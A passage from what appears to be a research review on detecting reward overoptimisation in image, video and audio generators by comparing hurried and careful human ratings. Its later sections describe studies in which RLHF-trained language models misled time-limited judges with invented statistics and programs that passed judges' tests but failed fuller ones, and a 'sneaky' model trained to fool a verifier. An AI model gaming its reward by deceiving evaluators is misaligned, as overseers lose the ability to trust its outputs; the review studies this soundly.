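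Checking pictures for defects can also give a different result from asking which picture people prefer. Before the preference test in *CSFlow*, participants checked single pictures for errors such as extra fingers or merged objects, with instructions to accept odd colours and textures. The pass rates were 54% for the new method and 55% for the original generator. But in the preference test, people clearly favoured the new method's pictures, apparently for their more realistic textures.

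Galinska and colleagues used only pairs in which both pictures had passed the check, which left 126 of 381. This was reasonable for a study of texture, but the same filter could hide reward overoptimisation. If training made the lighting better and the hands worse, the filter would discard the pictures with bad hands before anyone could say they disliked them.

A study should not compare casual ratings of liking with careful counts of defects, because the result would mix the effect of closer inspection with the effect of asking a different question. Marking defects with a brush is more useful as an additional measurement, made by separate annotators. Each brush mark has a definite size, so researchers could calculate the visual angle of each defect and predict which ones a thumbnail would hide. They could then check the prediction by asking other annotators to mark the thumbnails.

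## Experiments that vary playback length and equipment

A viewer can take in a whole picture at once, but a song or video takes time to play. Someone who stops a three-minute song after five seconds has heard less than 3% of it. A casual condition for sound or video can limit how much raters play, the equipment they use, or both. The two limits hide different defects.

### Headphones, loudspeakers and background noise

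*Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test* (Naderi and Möller, 2020) measured how much noisier a speech recording must be before people notice. Participants heard two versions of the same recording and chose the better one, or said they could not tell. The speech was always 50 decibels (dB) above the noise in one version, while in the other it started at 35 dB above the noise and changed in 1 dB steps, following an adaptive staircase like the one in *HYPE*. The threshold is the average difference between the two versions at the points where the staircase changed direction.

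The analysis covers 19 people, who each took the test on three devices, both in a silent room and with simulated traffic noise.

| Listening condition | Smallest noticeable difference |
|---|---|
| Loudspeaker | 12.4 dB |
| Participants' own headphones | 9.3 dB |
| Laboratory headphones | 10.1 dB |
| Silent room, all devices | 9.9 dB |
| Traffic noise, all devices | 11.3 dB |

The device clearly affected how powerful the noise had to be before people noticed it (F(2,36) = 21.8, p < 0.001; F is the ratio of the variation between devices to the unexplained variation). The noise had to be about twice as powerful over the loudspeaker as on people's own headphones. Traffic raised the required power by about 40%.

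Participants' own headphones and the laboratory's did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.369), so careful raters can probably work at home with their own. However, a study of 19 people could easily miss a small difference, and the two kinds of headphones seemed to perform differently in the silent room but similarly in traffic.

A loudspeaker is a fairly mild casual condition, because it hides only defects that are loud enough to notice on headphones but too quiet to notice over the loudspeaker. Suppose a voice generator produces speech 39 dB above its own hiss. Most people comparing it with the cleaner version would notice the hiss on headphones and miss it over the loudspeaker. At 30 dB they would notice it on both, and at 45 dB on neither. Clicks and metallic tones may have quite different thresholds from steady noise.

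Naderi and Möller did not test phones. A phone's small speaker on a busy street presumably makes flaws harder to hear than a loudspeaker in a quiet laboratory does, but a phone with good headphones could be suitable for careful ratings. Researchers should therefore tell raters which speaker or headphones to use and where to listen, and check that they comply.

Naderi and Möller offer a quick check for this purpose, using four pairs of recordings. The two recordings in each pair differ by a fixed amount, such as 10 dB, and people pass if they judge enough pairs correctly. If casual raters passed as often as careful ones, their equipment would not be limiting them much.

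In a second experiment, workers on Mechanical Turk took this check and then rated speech with 12 kinds of damage. Those who failed rated noisy recordings higher than those who passed did, but rated recordings that were too quiet lower. Poor listening conditions can therefore widen or narrow the casual-careful gap. If reward training made a generator's speech quieter, casual ratings would drop and hide some of the growth in the gap. Playing the outputs of all checkpoints at the same loudness would prevent this. The workers who failed may also have been less attentive, so their ratings do not isolate the effect of equipment.

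### What a short excerpt leaves out

How much a short excerpt hides depends on how the defect is spread over time. A steady hiss is in every excerpt, so playing more of the recording hardly helps. A single mouth click is audible only if the excerpt includes it. If the whole recording lasts *L* seconds and the excerpt is a random stretch of *l* seconds, the chance of that is about *l*/*L*. In the simple model from earlier, the share of such defects that casual raters notice is then

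p_casual = p_careful × l/L,

and the gap becomes p_careful × (1 − l/L) × d. With 5 seconds out of 30, casual raters avoid five sixths of the penalty that careful raters apply.

Other defects are not present in any short excerpt. A generator that keeps looping an eight-second phrase sounds normal until the phrase repeats. For this defect, p_casual is zero whichever five seconds the experimenter chooses.

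Video has the same range of defects. *KeyFrame-Compass* (2026), a scheme for checking generated video, distinguishes sudden jumps between frames, stalled or repeated motion, objects that melt into something else, and recurring flicker. Raters have to play the video to see any of these, but a one-second clip from the right place would show most of them.

| Defect | What a rater probably has to hear or see |
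|---|---|
| Steady hiss or metallic tone | Any second of sound |
| Blur or wrong colour throughout | Any frame |
| Recurring flicker | Almost any second of playback |
| A click, a jump or a melting hand | The moment when it happens |
| Flat pitch | A few sentences |
| A looping phrase | More than one full cycle |
| A voice or face that gradually changes | The beginning and the end |
| Missing musical structure | Most of the piece |

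These differences matter for the choice of excerpt. If casual raters always hear the opening, they will never hear a voice that has drifted.

### Half a second of music

People decide very quickly how much they like a piece of music. Belfi, Kasdan and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid Timing of Musical Aesthetic Judgments*, played excerpts of classical, jazz and electronic music lasting from a quarter of a second to 10 seconds, and listeners rated how much they liked each one on a nine-point scale. Their ratings matched their ratings of the longest excerpts well after half a second for electronic music and three quarters of a second for classical and jazz. Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, describe ratings of the half-second excerpts as highly correlated with ratings of longer ones.

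Familiar pieces took slightly longer than unfamiliar ones (750 versus 500 milliseconds), but the eventual match was better. When people rated 60-second excerpts continuously, their ratings of the pieces they liked most and least diverged within 3 seconds.

The pattern may hold for whole songs. Medical Xpress (2023) reports a study in which people's ratings of clips predicted whether they would like the entire song, regardless of the clip's length.

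These results do not show that short excerpts are enough to judge a generator. The "long" excerpts in the work by Belfi and colleagues lasted 10 seconds, too short for anyone to tell whether a melody develops. Songs that people composed and recorded also tend to be consistent, so the first few seconds are a good guide to the rest. But when a generator is trained on ratings of short excerpts, like the piano generator described earlier, the training does not reward it for keeping up the quality after the excerpt ends.

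Some evidence suggests that trained listeners rate longer excerpts higher. *A Perceptual Measure for Evaluating the Resynthesis of Automatic Music Transcriptions* (2022) cites a study in which music students rated 60-second excerpts of children's choral singing higher than 20-second ones. It cites another in which music students rated bad band performances higher when they heard long excerpts than when they heard short ones. If so, the gap between casual and careful ratings would be negative before reward training. If length raises ratings more for bad performances, its effect would also change as training changed the quality of the outputs, so comparing checkpoints would not remove it.

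Researchers could test in advance whether a listening condition is long enough for raters to notice missing structure. They could cut good two-minute pieces into ten-second segments, shuffle the segments, smooth the joins and have people rate both versions in that condition. If the shuffled pieces scored as well as the originals, raters would be unlikely to notice when a generator's music lacks overall structure.

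### Sentences and paragraphs of synthetic speech

Speech provides the clearest evidence that length can count against generated output in particular. *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Clark, Silen and colleagues, 2019) used 103 news paragraphs, averaging three sentences each, in both a human reading and a synthetic voice from Google. People heard either whole paragraphs or isolated sentences and rated their naturalness from 1 to 5. Each item received eight ratings, and the researchers discarded those from people without headphones.

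Human speech scored slightly higher in paragraphs than in isolated sentences, while synthetic speech scored lower in paragraphs. A general dislike of long recordings would have lowered the paragraph scores for both. If the sentences are the casual condition and the paragraphs the careful one, the gap (casual score minus careful score) is negative for human speech and positive for synthetic speech. The paper compares conditions in pairs and does not test the difference between these two gaps, but the proposed test would check for the same kind of difference between an early and a late checkpoint.

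The synthetic voice generated each sentence without regard to the others, so its intonation may not have suited the paragraph. Clark, Silen and colleagues offer two other explanations. Longer recordings may demand more mental effort, or listeners may judge a recording by its worst moment, and a longer one has more chances of a bad moment. If the second explanation is right, a paragraph's rating should depend mostly on its worst sentence. But paragraph ratings correlated less with the rating of the lowest-rated sentence (0.23) than with the average sentence rating (0.30) or that of the highest-rated sentence (0.35). With so few paragraphs, these correlations are too close together to confirm or rule out that explanation.

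Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only 12% of the variation in paragraph ratings, so sentence ratings are a poor substitute. The correlations must be weak partly because of noise, since every paragraph came from the same voice and eight ratings give an imprecise average.

The experiment also showed that ratings depend on what people have just heard. Listeners rated a synthetic sentence higher after another synthetic sentence than on its own, and lower after a human one. They were judging whether the sentence was appropriate in its context, which differs slightly from judging naturalness. Still, a late checkpoint could get lower ratings simply because its output follows a cleaner one from an early checkpoint. Casual and careful raters should therefore hear the same mixture of checkpoints in random order.

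### Voices that drift

Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech*, define speaker drift as a subtle, gradual change in the perceived speaker within one utterance. They note that it is often imperceptible from moment to moment.

Lim, Woo and Kim (2026), in *Speaking Longer Than Learned*, measured drift in recordings up to about four minutes long. They used an automatic measure to compare each stretch of speech with a sample of the voice the generator was supposed to copy. A similarity of 1 would mean a perfect match. They also modified one generator, VoXtream2, to give more weight to the sample.

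| Speech | Similarity, first 30 seconds | Similarity, 180–210 seconds | Word errors | Listener rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.9% | 4.39 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.78 | 0.56 | 1.6% | 4.22 |
| VoXtream2 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 8.6% | 4.03 |
| VoXtream2, modified | 0.77 | 0.75 | 3.6% | 4.03 |

Qwen3-TTS drifted the most, though it got nearly every word right. Testing only its first 30 seconds would have missed most of the drift. The *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in speech of up to about an hour, where drift was a bigger obstacle than wrong words.

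However, listeners did not seem to mind the drift or the word errors. The modification nearly eliminated VoXtream2's drift and more than halved its word errors, yet its rating stayed at 4.03. Qwen3-TTS scored higher than the modified version despite drifting much more. The 158 listeners rated overall naturalness and audio quality, and a recording can sound natural throughout even if the speaker changes. Careful raters may therefore need a specific question, such as whether the same person is speaking at the end as at the start.

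Playing the first and last ten seconds of a recording back to back would make drift much easier to hear. But audiobook listeners never hear the two ends together, so a study should treat this comparison as an additional measurement, separate from the careful ratings.

People can also mark problems as they listen. *Location, Location* (2021) describes a system in which a group of listeners press a button whenever they hear something odd in synthetic speech. A researcher could use the times of the presses to work out which excerpts would have contained the problem.

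Generators drift even without reward training, so the gap between ratings of short and long excerpts could already be large at the first checkpoint.

### How long a video clip needs to be

Tests of video compression traditionally use 10-second clips, the length that the International Telecommunication Union recommends. In *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment* (2016), Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues tested whether shorter clips would be enough. Their 24 participants watched four scenes at lengths of 1.5, 3, 5, 7 and 10 seconds. Each trial paired the original with a version damaged by compression or blur, and participants rated both on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The score was the original's rating minus the damaged version's.

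The damage lowered ratings by 24 points on average. The drop grew slightly with clip length up to 7 seconds. It was significantly smaller at 1.5 seconds than at 5, 7 or 10, but those three lengths did not differ significantly from one another. Each drop is measured against the rating of an undamaged clip of the same length, so any general preference for longer clips cancels out.

Clip length mattered most for moderate damage. The two most severe kinds were obvious even in 1.5 seconds, and the faintest was hard to see at any length. If hidden defects grow steadily during reward training, the gap between short and long clips might therefore widen, then shrink as the defects become obvious.

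One scene departed from the pattern, with a penalty that rose sharply between 7 and 10 seconds. The camera stopped moving and text was visible in its last three seconds, which probably made the damage easier to see. The effect of a longer clip can therefore depend more on what the added seconds show than on how many there are.

Mercer Moss and colleagues recommend 5-second clips, and in *Optimal Presentation Duration for Video Quality Assessment* they extend this to tests in which people rate one clip at a time. Clips this short suit tests of compression, which damages nearly every frame, but are less safe for generated video, where a character's face may change only after 8 seconds.

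Long clips can make people more lenient. Mercer Moss and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which clips of 60, 120 and 240 seconds received higher ratings than clips of 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The researchers who ran it suggested that people had become absorbed in the content. A careful-rating condition with long videos might therefore need pauses or replay to keep viewers critical.

### Replay and inspection of generated video

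Researchers who study generated video often allow replay but seldom vary it. Published experiments that randomly assign people to one viewing, several viewings or slow motion are hard to find.

In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), people could replay each of 36 clips as often as they liked before deciding whether it was real. *DF26* (2026) allowed up to 10 replays and recorded the time from the first play to the answer. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers could replay a video and consult a sheet of 16 still frames, with no minimum viewing time. They correctly identified generated videos in 60.3% of their judgements. None of these designs can show how replaying affected people's judgements.

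*ArtiFix* (2026), a method for repairing generated videos, gives a practical reason to repeat a clip: many artifacts appear only in motion, and a viewer has just a few seconds to find them. Its human study looped each set of videos three times and marked the edited area in red. The marking helped viewers judge repairs, but it would spoil a comparison of casual and careful ratings because it would show casual viewers where to look.

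Replaying a clip that has no defects may not change how much people like it. Isik and Vessel showed 50 people the same 30-second films of landscapes and dance twice in one day, and the overall ratings did not change significantly. This result would make boredom a less likely explanation if people rated a late checkpoint's clips lower after a second viewing.

Casual and careful conditions can also differ in task while playback stays the same. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), participants first watched 20 five-second videos as they would any online content and summarised each in a sentence. They then inspected another 20 for signs of AI generation. This design separates the effect of attention from that of video length, but it doesn't control for order because the inspection always came second.

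*GeneVA* (Kang, Silva and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how current practice mixes casual equipment with careful inspection. The researchers collected reports of artifacts in 16,356 generated videos, which last 3.2 seconds on average. Participants used their own computers, and the researchers set no display requirements because they wanted realistic viewing conditions. But each participant had to watch the whole clip, could then jump to any frame, and rated the video only after marking its defects.

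Participants could report at most five artifacts per video, because Kang and colleagues wanted them to report what a typical user would notice instead of scrutinising every frame. The cap probably had little effect on their data, since the average was between about 0.8 and 1.6 artifacts for each generator and type of prompt match. It could matter more for a badly overoptimised generator. If an early checkpoint's clip had four visible defects and a late one's had eight, participants could report all four in the first but only five in the second.

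### Listening time that people choose themselves

*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that records how long people listen before they vote. A visitor types a prompt and receives two tracks from different generators. The site hides the length of each track, and the visitor can play the tracks in any order and stop at any time. The visitor can vote only after playing at least 4 seconds of each track. The site stores the vote, the time spent on each track and the moment of every play and pause.

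Music suits records of listening time because people have to hear it in real time, whereas an image can stay on the screen while the visitor looks elsewhere. Kim and colleagues report that most voting sites for other kinds of AI output collect only simple choices between two outputs. Some image and video sites may log viewing time privately, but they do not seem to publish it routinely.

Kim and colleagues released the site before it had enough votes for a leaderboard, and no published analysis seems to relate its listening times to its votes. People stop early when they dislike a track, so listening time depends partly on their opinion and is an unreliable way to separate casual ratings from careful ones.

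Suppose an early checkpoint makes 50 good tracks and 50 bad ones. Everyone rates the good tracks 6 and the bad ones 3, however long they listen. People stop early on 80% of the bad tracks and 20% of the good ones. A later checkpoint makes 80 good tracks and 20 bad ones, and people behave the same way.

| Checkpoint | Mean rating after short listens | Mean rating after long listens | Apparent gap |
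|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.6 | 5.4 | −1.8 |
| Late | 4.5 | 5.8 | −1.3 |

The apparent gap grows by 0.5 points even though the generator has improved and no track has a hidden defect. Comparing checkpoints does not remove this error, because training changed the mix of tracks and therefore which listeners stopped early on which tracks. Other listening habits could distort the figures differently. For example, people may listen longer when they find a choice difficult, and conscientious people may both listen longer and give lower ratings.

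Adjusting for the prompt or for each visitor's usual listening time would help a little, but it cannot account for a visitor's reaction to the particular track. Randomly assigning the playback length can, because the researcher sets it before anyone hears the music. A site like Music Arena could approximate this by randomising the minimum listening time, say 4 seconds for some votes and 30 for others. Some visitors given the 4-second minimum would still listen for longer, so the comparison should group votes by the assigned minimum rather than by actual listening time.

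Researchers could still use the existing logs to design an experiment. The typical listening time would suggest a realistic playback length for the casual condition, and a cluster of pauses at the same point in a track might indicate a defect there.

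## Time-limited judges of outputs optimised against a model

Most of the experiments on viewing time, size and playback used outputs that had not been optimised to score well with a model. They show what people miss in a hurry, but not whether optimisation adds to the flaws they miss. Two studies come closer to the proposed test because they had hurried people judge optimised outputs. One used photographs altered to fool image-recognition networks, and the other used language models trained with a reward.

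### Photographs altered to fool ten networks

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. For instance, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat can make a network label it a dog, although people still see a cat. To find such a pattern, a program calculates how each pixel affects the network's answer, changes each pixel slightly to make "dog" more likely, and repeats the process.

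Researchers cannot optimise an image directly against a person. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) explains that human perception varies from one trial to the next and does not provide the gradients that the method needs. Researchers therefore optimise the image against a model and then check whether it affects people too. Reward training is similar in that the reward model takes the place of human raters.

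In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, because a pattern that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They changed pixel values by at most 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. People could see the pattern, but the researchers judged it too weak to change what someone with unlimited time would think the photograph showed.

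The 38 participants sat 61 cm from a screen in a dimly lit room. Each image appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten noise masks. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to classify the image as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

People might make more mistakes with altered photographs simply because the added pattern makes the photographs harder to see. To check this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each pattern upside down before adding it. The flipped pattern has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the object. It changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the original patterns succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

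They also ran trials with no right answer. In a cat-or-dog session, the participant might see an aeroplane with a pattern that pushed networks towards "dog". If the pattern only reduced image quality, it would not favour either button, and people should choose "dog" half the time. They chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time in all three groups, and most often with spiders and snakes.

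When the right answer was available, people made more mistakes with the original patterns than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) includes the same experiment and gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase in the error rate. Accuracy was lower with the original patterns for 22 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who judged vegetables.

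In the trials with no right answer, the pattern significantly influenced people's quicker answers but not their slower ones. This is weak evidence of a difference between casual and careful judgement, because everyone saw the images equally briefly and people chose how quickly to answer. Perhaps they answered quickly because the pattern had already convinced them.

### What happens when people look for longer

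Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their images fool people who are short of time but not people who can look for as long as they like. They had little evidence for the second claim, only their own inspection of the images and an email survey in which 13 participants looked at one altered photograph of a spider without a time limit.

Veerabadran and colleagues later tested this with 50 online participants, who classified cats and dogs with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% for the altered images and 8.9% for the controls. The difference of 4.6 points is within the 4 to 9 point range found with brief views. Participants made fewer mistakes with unlimited time, but the extra time may have done little to reduce the additional mistakes that the pattern caused.

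The difference in differences is the extra errors under brief viewing minus the extra errors under unlimited viewing. Using the middle of the range for brief viewing, this is 6.5 − 4.6 = 1.9 points, but the true difference could easily be zero. The comparison is also rough, because the brief figure covers all three pairs of classes and the two experiments used different participants and settings. The 2018 study is therefore good evidence that optimisation against networks can affect hurried people, but poor evidence that it affects them more than people with unlimited time.

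Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that some of the extra errors arose because the patterns covered parts of the image that people needed to see. They avoided this problem in further experiments by using weaker patterns, which changed pixel values by between 2 and 16. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a particular object.

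In one of these experiments, the photograph showed something unrelated to either target, such as an omelette. One version had a pattern that pushed networks towards "cat", and the other had a pattern that pushed them towards "truck". Participants judged which version looked more like a cat or, in other blocks, more like a truck. They chose the version the networks favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and stronger patterns had larger effects. At the weakest setting, people agreed with the networks on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the patterns.

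People made few mistakes when classifying single images, even those with the strongest of these patterns. Their influence appeared only when people compared two nearly identical pictures. Reward models often learn from side-by-side votes, so a similar influence could affect those votes even if no voter would mention it when describing a picture.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced much larger effects by optimising against a different kind of model, networks trained to withstand adversarial examples. These networks' responses resemble human ones more closely. Online participants saw each altered image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. With the largest changes, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of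 the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to these results. If the effect is equally strong at every viewing time, comparing casual and careful ratings cannot detect it. But even 800 milliseconds is only a glance, and some of the altered images may contain enough features of the new animal that it is debatable whether seeing that animal is a mistake.

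How well people and networks agree about adversarial images also depends on the experiment. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could anticipate the labels machines would give to a wide range of such images. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found only weak agreement, which dropped almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Some people seemed to make educated guesses from features such as colour. Elsayed and colleagues also restricted people to two answers, so the effects they found might be smaller if people could describe the images freely.

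### Language models before and after reward training

The second study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, is closer to the proposed test because it used reward training. In one of its two tasks, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve a problem.

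The researchers used three rewards:

- a reward model that imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages;
- a reward model trained on general votes between language models on the website Chatbot Arena;
- for programs, an automatic reward for passing the two simplest unit tests, which check whether a program gives the right output for a particular input.

They chose the third reward after watching how their judges worked. The judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The automatic reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between the judges themselves.

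Thirty-five judges, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to assess each answer to a question about a passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to assess each program and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after reward training.

The careful standard was correctness. For each question about a passage, three to five other people had worked out the answer without a time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's unit tests for its problem, an average of 34. People had also written these tests without a time limit.

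| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The judges approved more outputs after training, although correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance.

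If approval is the casual rating and correctness the careful one, the casual-careful gap equals false approvals minus false rejections, each as a share of all outputs, and the error rate equals their sum. With the task-specific reward, the gap grew by about 6.0 points and the error rate by 15.6. Assuming that correctness did not change, false approvals rose by (15.6 + 6.0) / 2 = 10.8 points and false rejections by 4.8. The gap grew by much less than the error rate because the rise in false rejections offset part of the rise in false approvals. Comparing average picture ratings could hide changes in the same way.

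Judges put as much effort into evaluating the model's outputs after it was trained as before. They used the full three minutes for answers from either model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Some of the trained model's arguments contained invented statistics that judges found persuasive. Its incorrect programs often passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote, while incorrect programs from before training usually failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but every test the judge tried. The program from before training passed 58.3% of the full set for the same problem, yet the judge easily saw that it was wrong.

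When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, correctness improved and approval rose only slightly or fell, so the gap, defined the same way, shrank. Whether reward training misled judges depended on what it rewarded.

The study does not show how much of the judges' error came from the time limit, because nobody judged the same outputs with more time. A passage of this length takes roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so three minutes was clearly too short to read it all. The people who supplied the correct answers had worked on the questions themselves and never saw the model's arguments. A judge given an hour might have found the invented statistics or still believed them.

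### A dispute about the reward

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examines the code and argues that flaws in the training probably caused much of the effect. In the passage task, neither reward model was given the passage during training of the language model, so they could reward an answer only for how plausible it sounded, not for whether it was correct. The language model was given only part of the passage, and in 86–88% of examples GPT-4o judged that this part did not contain enough information to answer the question.

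Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages and prompts to reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

They then removed the restored text but kept the other changes. Correctness stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline may therefore have depended partly on the older language model or its prompts, not only on the shortened passages.

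The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two settings. For programs, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens. This might have encouraged dense programs that were hard for judges to follow, but the critics did not test this.

The original researchers replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article. They added that shortened inputs are common in widely used training software. They still considered the effect on human judges unintended because they had not instructed the language model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. However,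 as Chandna and colleagues point out, the original paper does not mention these choices. It also describes the training as standard practice.

The criticism makes it doubtful that reward training usually has such large effects on language models. But the judges did accept more wrong outputs from these models, so the criticism does not overturn the human results. The critics also agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

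A reward model that is not given a passage cannot evaluate whether an answer about it is right, much as the piano reward model described earlier cannot evaluate the structure of a whole piece. The comparison is weaker for still images, because an image reward model normally receives the whole picture.

### From text to pictures and music

Neither study varies both the amount of optimisation and the time that judges have:

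| | Elsayed and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Individual photographs | A language model | An image, video or audio generator |
| Against | Ten networks | A reward model or two unit tests | A reward model |
| Stages compared | Original and altered photographs | Before and after training | Several checkpoints |
| Judges' time | 63–71 milliseconds | 3 or 10 minutes | Short and long |
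| Careful standard | What the original photograph showed | Untimed answers or all unit tests | Careful ratings of the same outputs |

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) gives some idea of what can happen between the beginning and end of training. It describes training a "sneaky" language model to write incorrect solutions to maths problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, would accept. Within each round of training, the solutions became steadily more convincing to the verifier, and some eventually scored at least as well as correct solutions from the first few rounds. Over later rounds, convincing errors became harder for the sneaky model to produce. The scores came from a program rather than people, and the training explicitly rewarded deception, so a media generator trained on ordinary ratings could follow a different course.

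Text also has an advantage over pictures and music because it more often has a correct answer to check against. A wrong answer about a passage is wrong even if every judge accepts it, so if approval rises and correctness doesn't, hurried judges have become less reliable. With a picture, people may enjoy it just as much if nobody notices a flaw such as slack strings on a tennis racket. If casual ratings of the picture rise and careful ones don't, the two conditions disagree more, but someone still has to decide which rating matters for the picture's intended use.

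Time limits also do not transfer directly from one task to another. Someone checking a long passage in three minutes has to rush, but accuracy in the photorealism experiment levelled off after 20 seconds.

A picture also can't include arguments for its own correctness as a written answer can, so invented evidence has no obvious visual equivalent. The programs are a closer comparison. Judges often looked first for familiar errors, and reward training produced programs with fewer of them. People tend to check generated images for anatomical flaws first, so a generator trained on their ratings might similarly learn to draw better hands but still draw warped tennis rackets.

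The finding that optimisation against a model can also shift hurried people's judgement does carry over to the proposed test. In both studies, people's answers changed even though nobody had optimised the outputs against those people. This weakens the objection that reward training might exploit only quirks of the reward model that any person would see through. The effect on people can still be much weaker than on models. The altered photographs fooled unfamiliar networks most of the time but raised human error rates by only a few points.

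Using several reward models may not remove the problem. The patterns that caused errors in ten networks at once also affected people, and a generator trained against several reward models might likewise exploit weaknesses those models share with people.

Some questions about media have correct answers, so a developer could use them to copy the design of the language-model study almost exactly. Hurried raters could judge whether a picture shows the five cups requested in the prompt, or whether a voice read every word of a script. Other people could then count the cups or compare the recording with the script, with no time limit. If hurried raters accepted more wrong outputs as training went on, that finding would not depend on anyone's taste.

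## Designing the full study and interpreting its result

A full study would follow one image generator through reward training and have separate groups rate the same outputs under casual and careful conditions. For video or sound, it would vary playback length instead of viewing time, and equipment instead of image size. The gap between casual and careful ratings could grow for reasons other than hidden defects, and most of the design serves to rule those out.

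### Checkpoints and prompts

Fixed step numbers are a poor guide to which checkpoints to compare, because training runs differ in length and in how quickly they deteriorate. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that under the HPSv2 reward, image quality started to collapse around step 160 while the reward kept rising. Hong and colleagues trained their generator for about 3,000 steps. Checkpoints at steps 500 and 1,000 would miss the start of the collapse in the *Pref-GRPO* run and cover only the first third of the longer one.

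Automatic scores are more useful for this. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a typical course, in which the training reward and a score that training did not use, PickScore, rose together at first. Later, PickScore stalled or declined. A researcher could save many checkpoints, plot both scores and choose five:

1. the generator before reward training;
2. a point midway through the joint rise;
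3. the peak of the unused score;
4. a point soon after that peak;
5. the checkpoint that the developer would release if the reward were the only guide.

The second checkpoint matters because careful ratings may peak before any automatic score does. The researcher should choose all five checkpoints from the automatic scores alone, before anyone rates an image. Picking a checkpoint because the hands in its images look bad would bias the result.

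Every checkpoint should generate one image per prompt, using the same prompts and the same random starting noise, and the researchers should keep the failures. Otherwise, a change in the gap between casual and careful ratings could come from different subjects or from selection. No rater should see the same prompt twice, because comparing images from two checkpoints makes defects easier to spot.

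Reward training can change the subjects a generator draws from the same prompts. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, it made the generator add people the prompt hadn't mentioned and drift towards an anime style. More people means more hands for careful raters to check, so the gap could grow even if the generator drew each hand as well as before. Such growth would still be an effect of training, but reporting the gap separately for images with and without people would help to explain it.

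The study gives evidence about a single training run, which is enough for a developer deciding whether to release one generator. A claim about a training method would need several runs.

### Assigning raters to conditions

Both conditions should use the same images, but each person should work in only one condition. Someone who has studied an image for 20 seconds can no longer give a first impression of it, and doing the casual rating first causes the problem that affected the saturation experiment by Reymond and colleagues. Giving each person different images in the two conditions would not be enough, because a rater who finds fused hands during the careful half will probably check hands during the casual half too.

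The study should assign raters to conditions at random, for the same reason that self-chosen listening times are unreliable. It should also recruit both groups from the same places. In *ODAQ* (2024), a collection of audio ratings on a 100-point scale, listeners in a US laboratory generally gave higher scores than listeners in a German one. The difference was about 6 to 12 points for deliberately muffled recordings and smaller for good ones. If the US listeners had been the casual group and quality had fallen during training, the gap between casual and careful ratings would have grown even without any hidden defects.

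Raters should not know what the study is testing or which checkpoint made an image. The human evaluation in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) did not meet this standard, because its only annotator was one of the paper's authors.

Excluding casual raters for being hasty would remove the behaviour the study is meant to measure. Filtering out careless voters made sense for Ban and colleagues, who did it before training their reward model. A fairer way to detect inattentive raters here is to include an item that anyone can judge in a second, such as a plain grey square, and apply the same pass mark to both groups.

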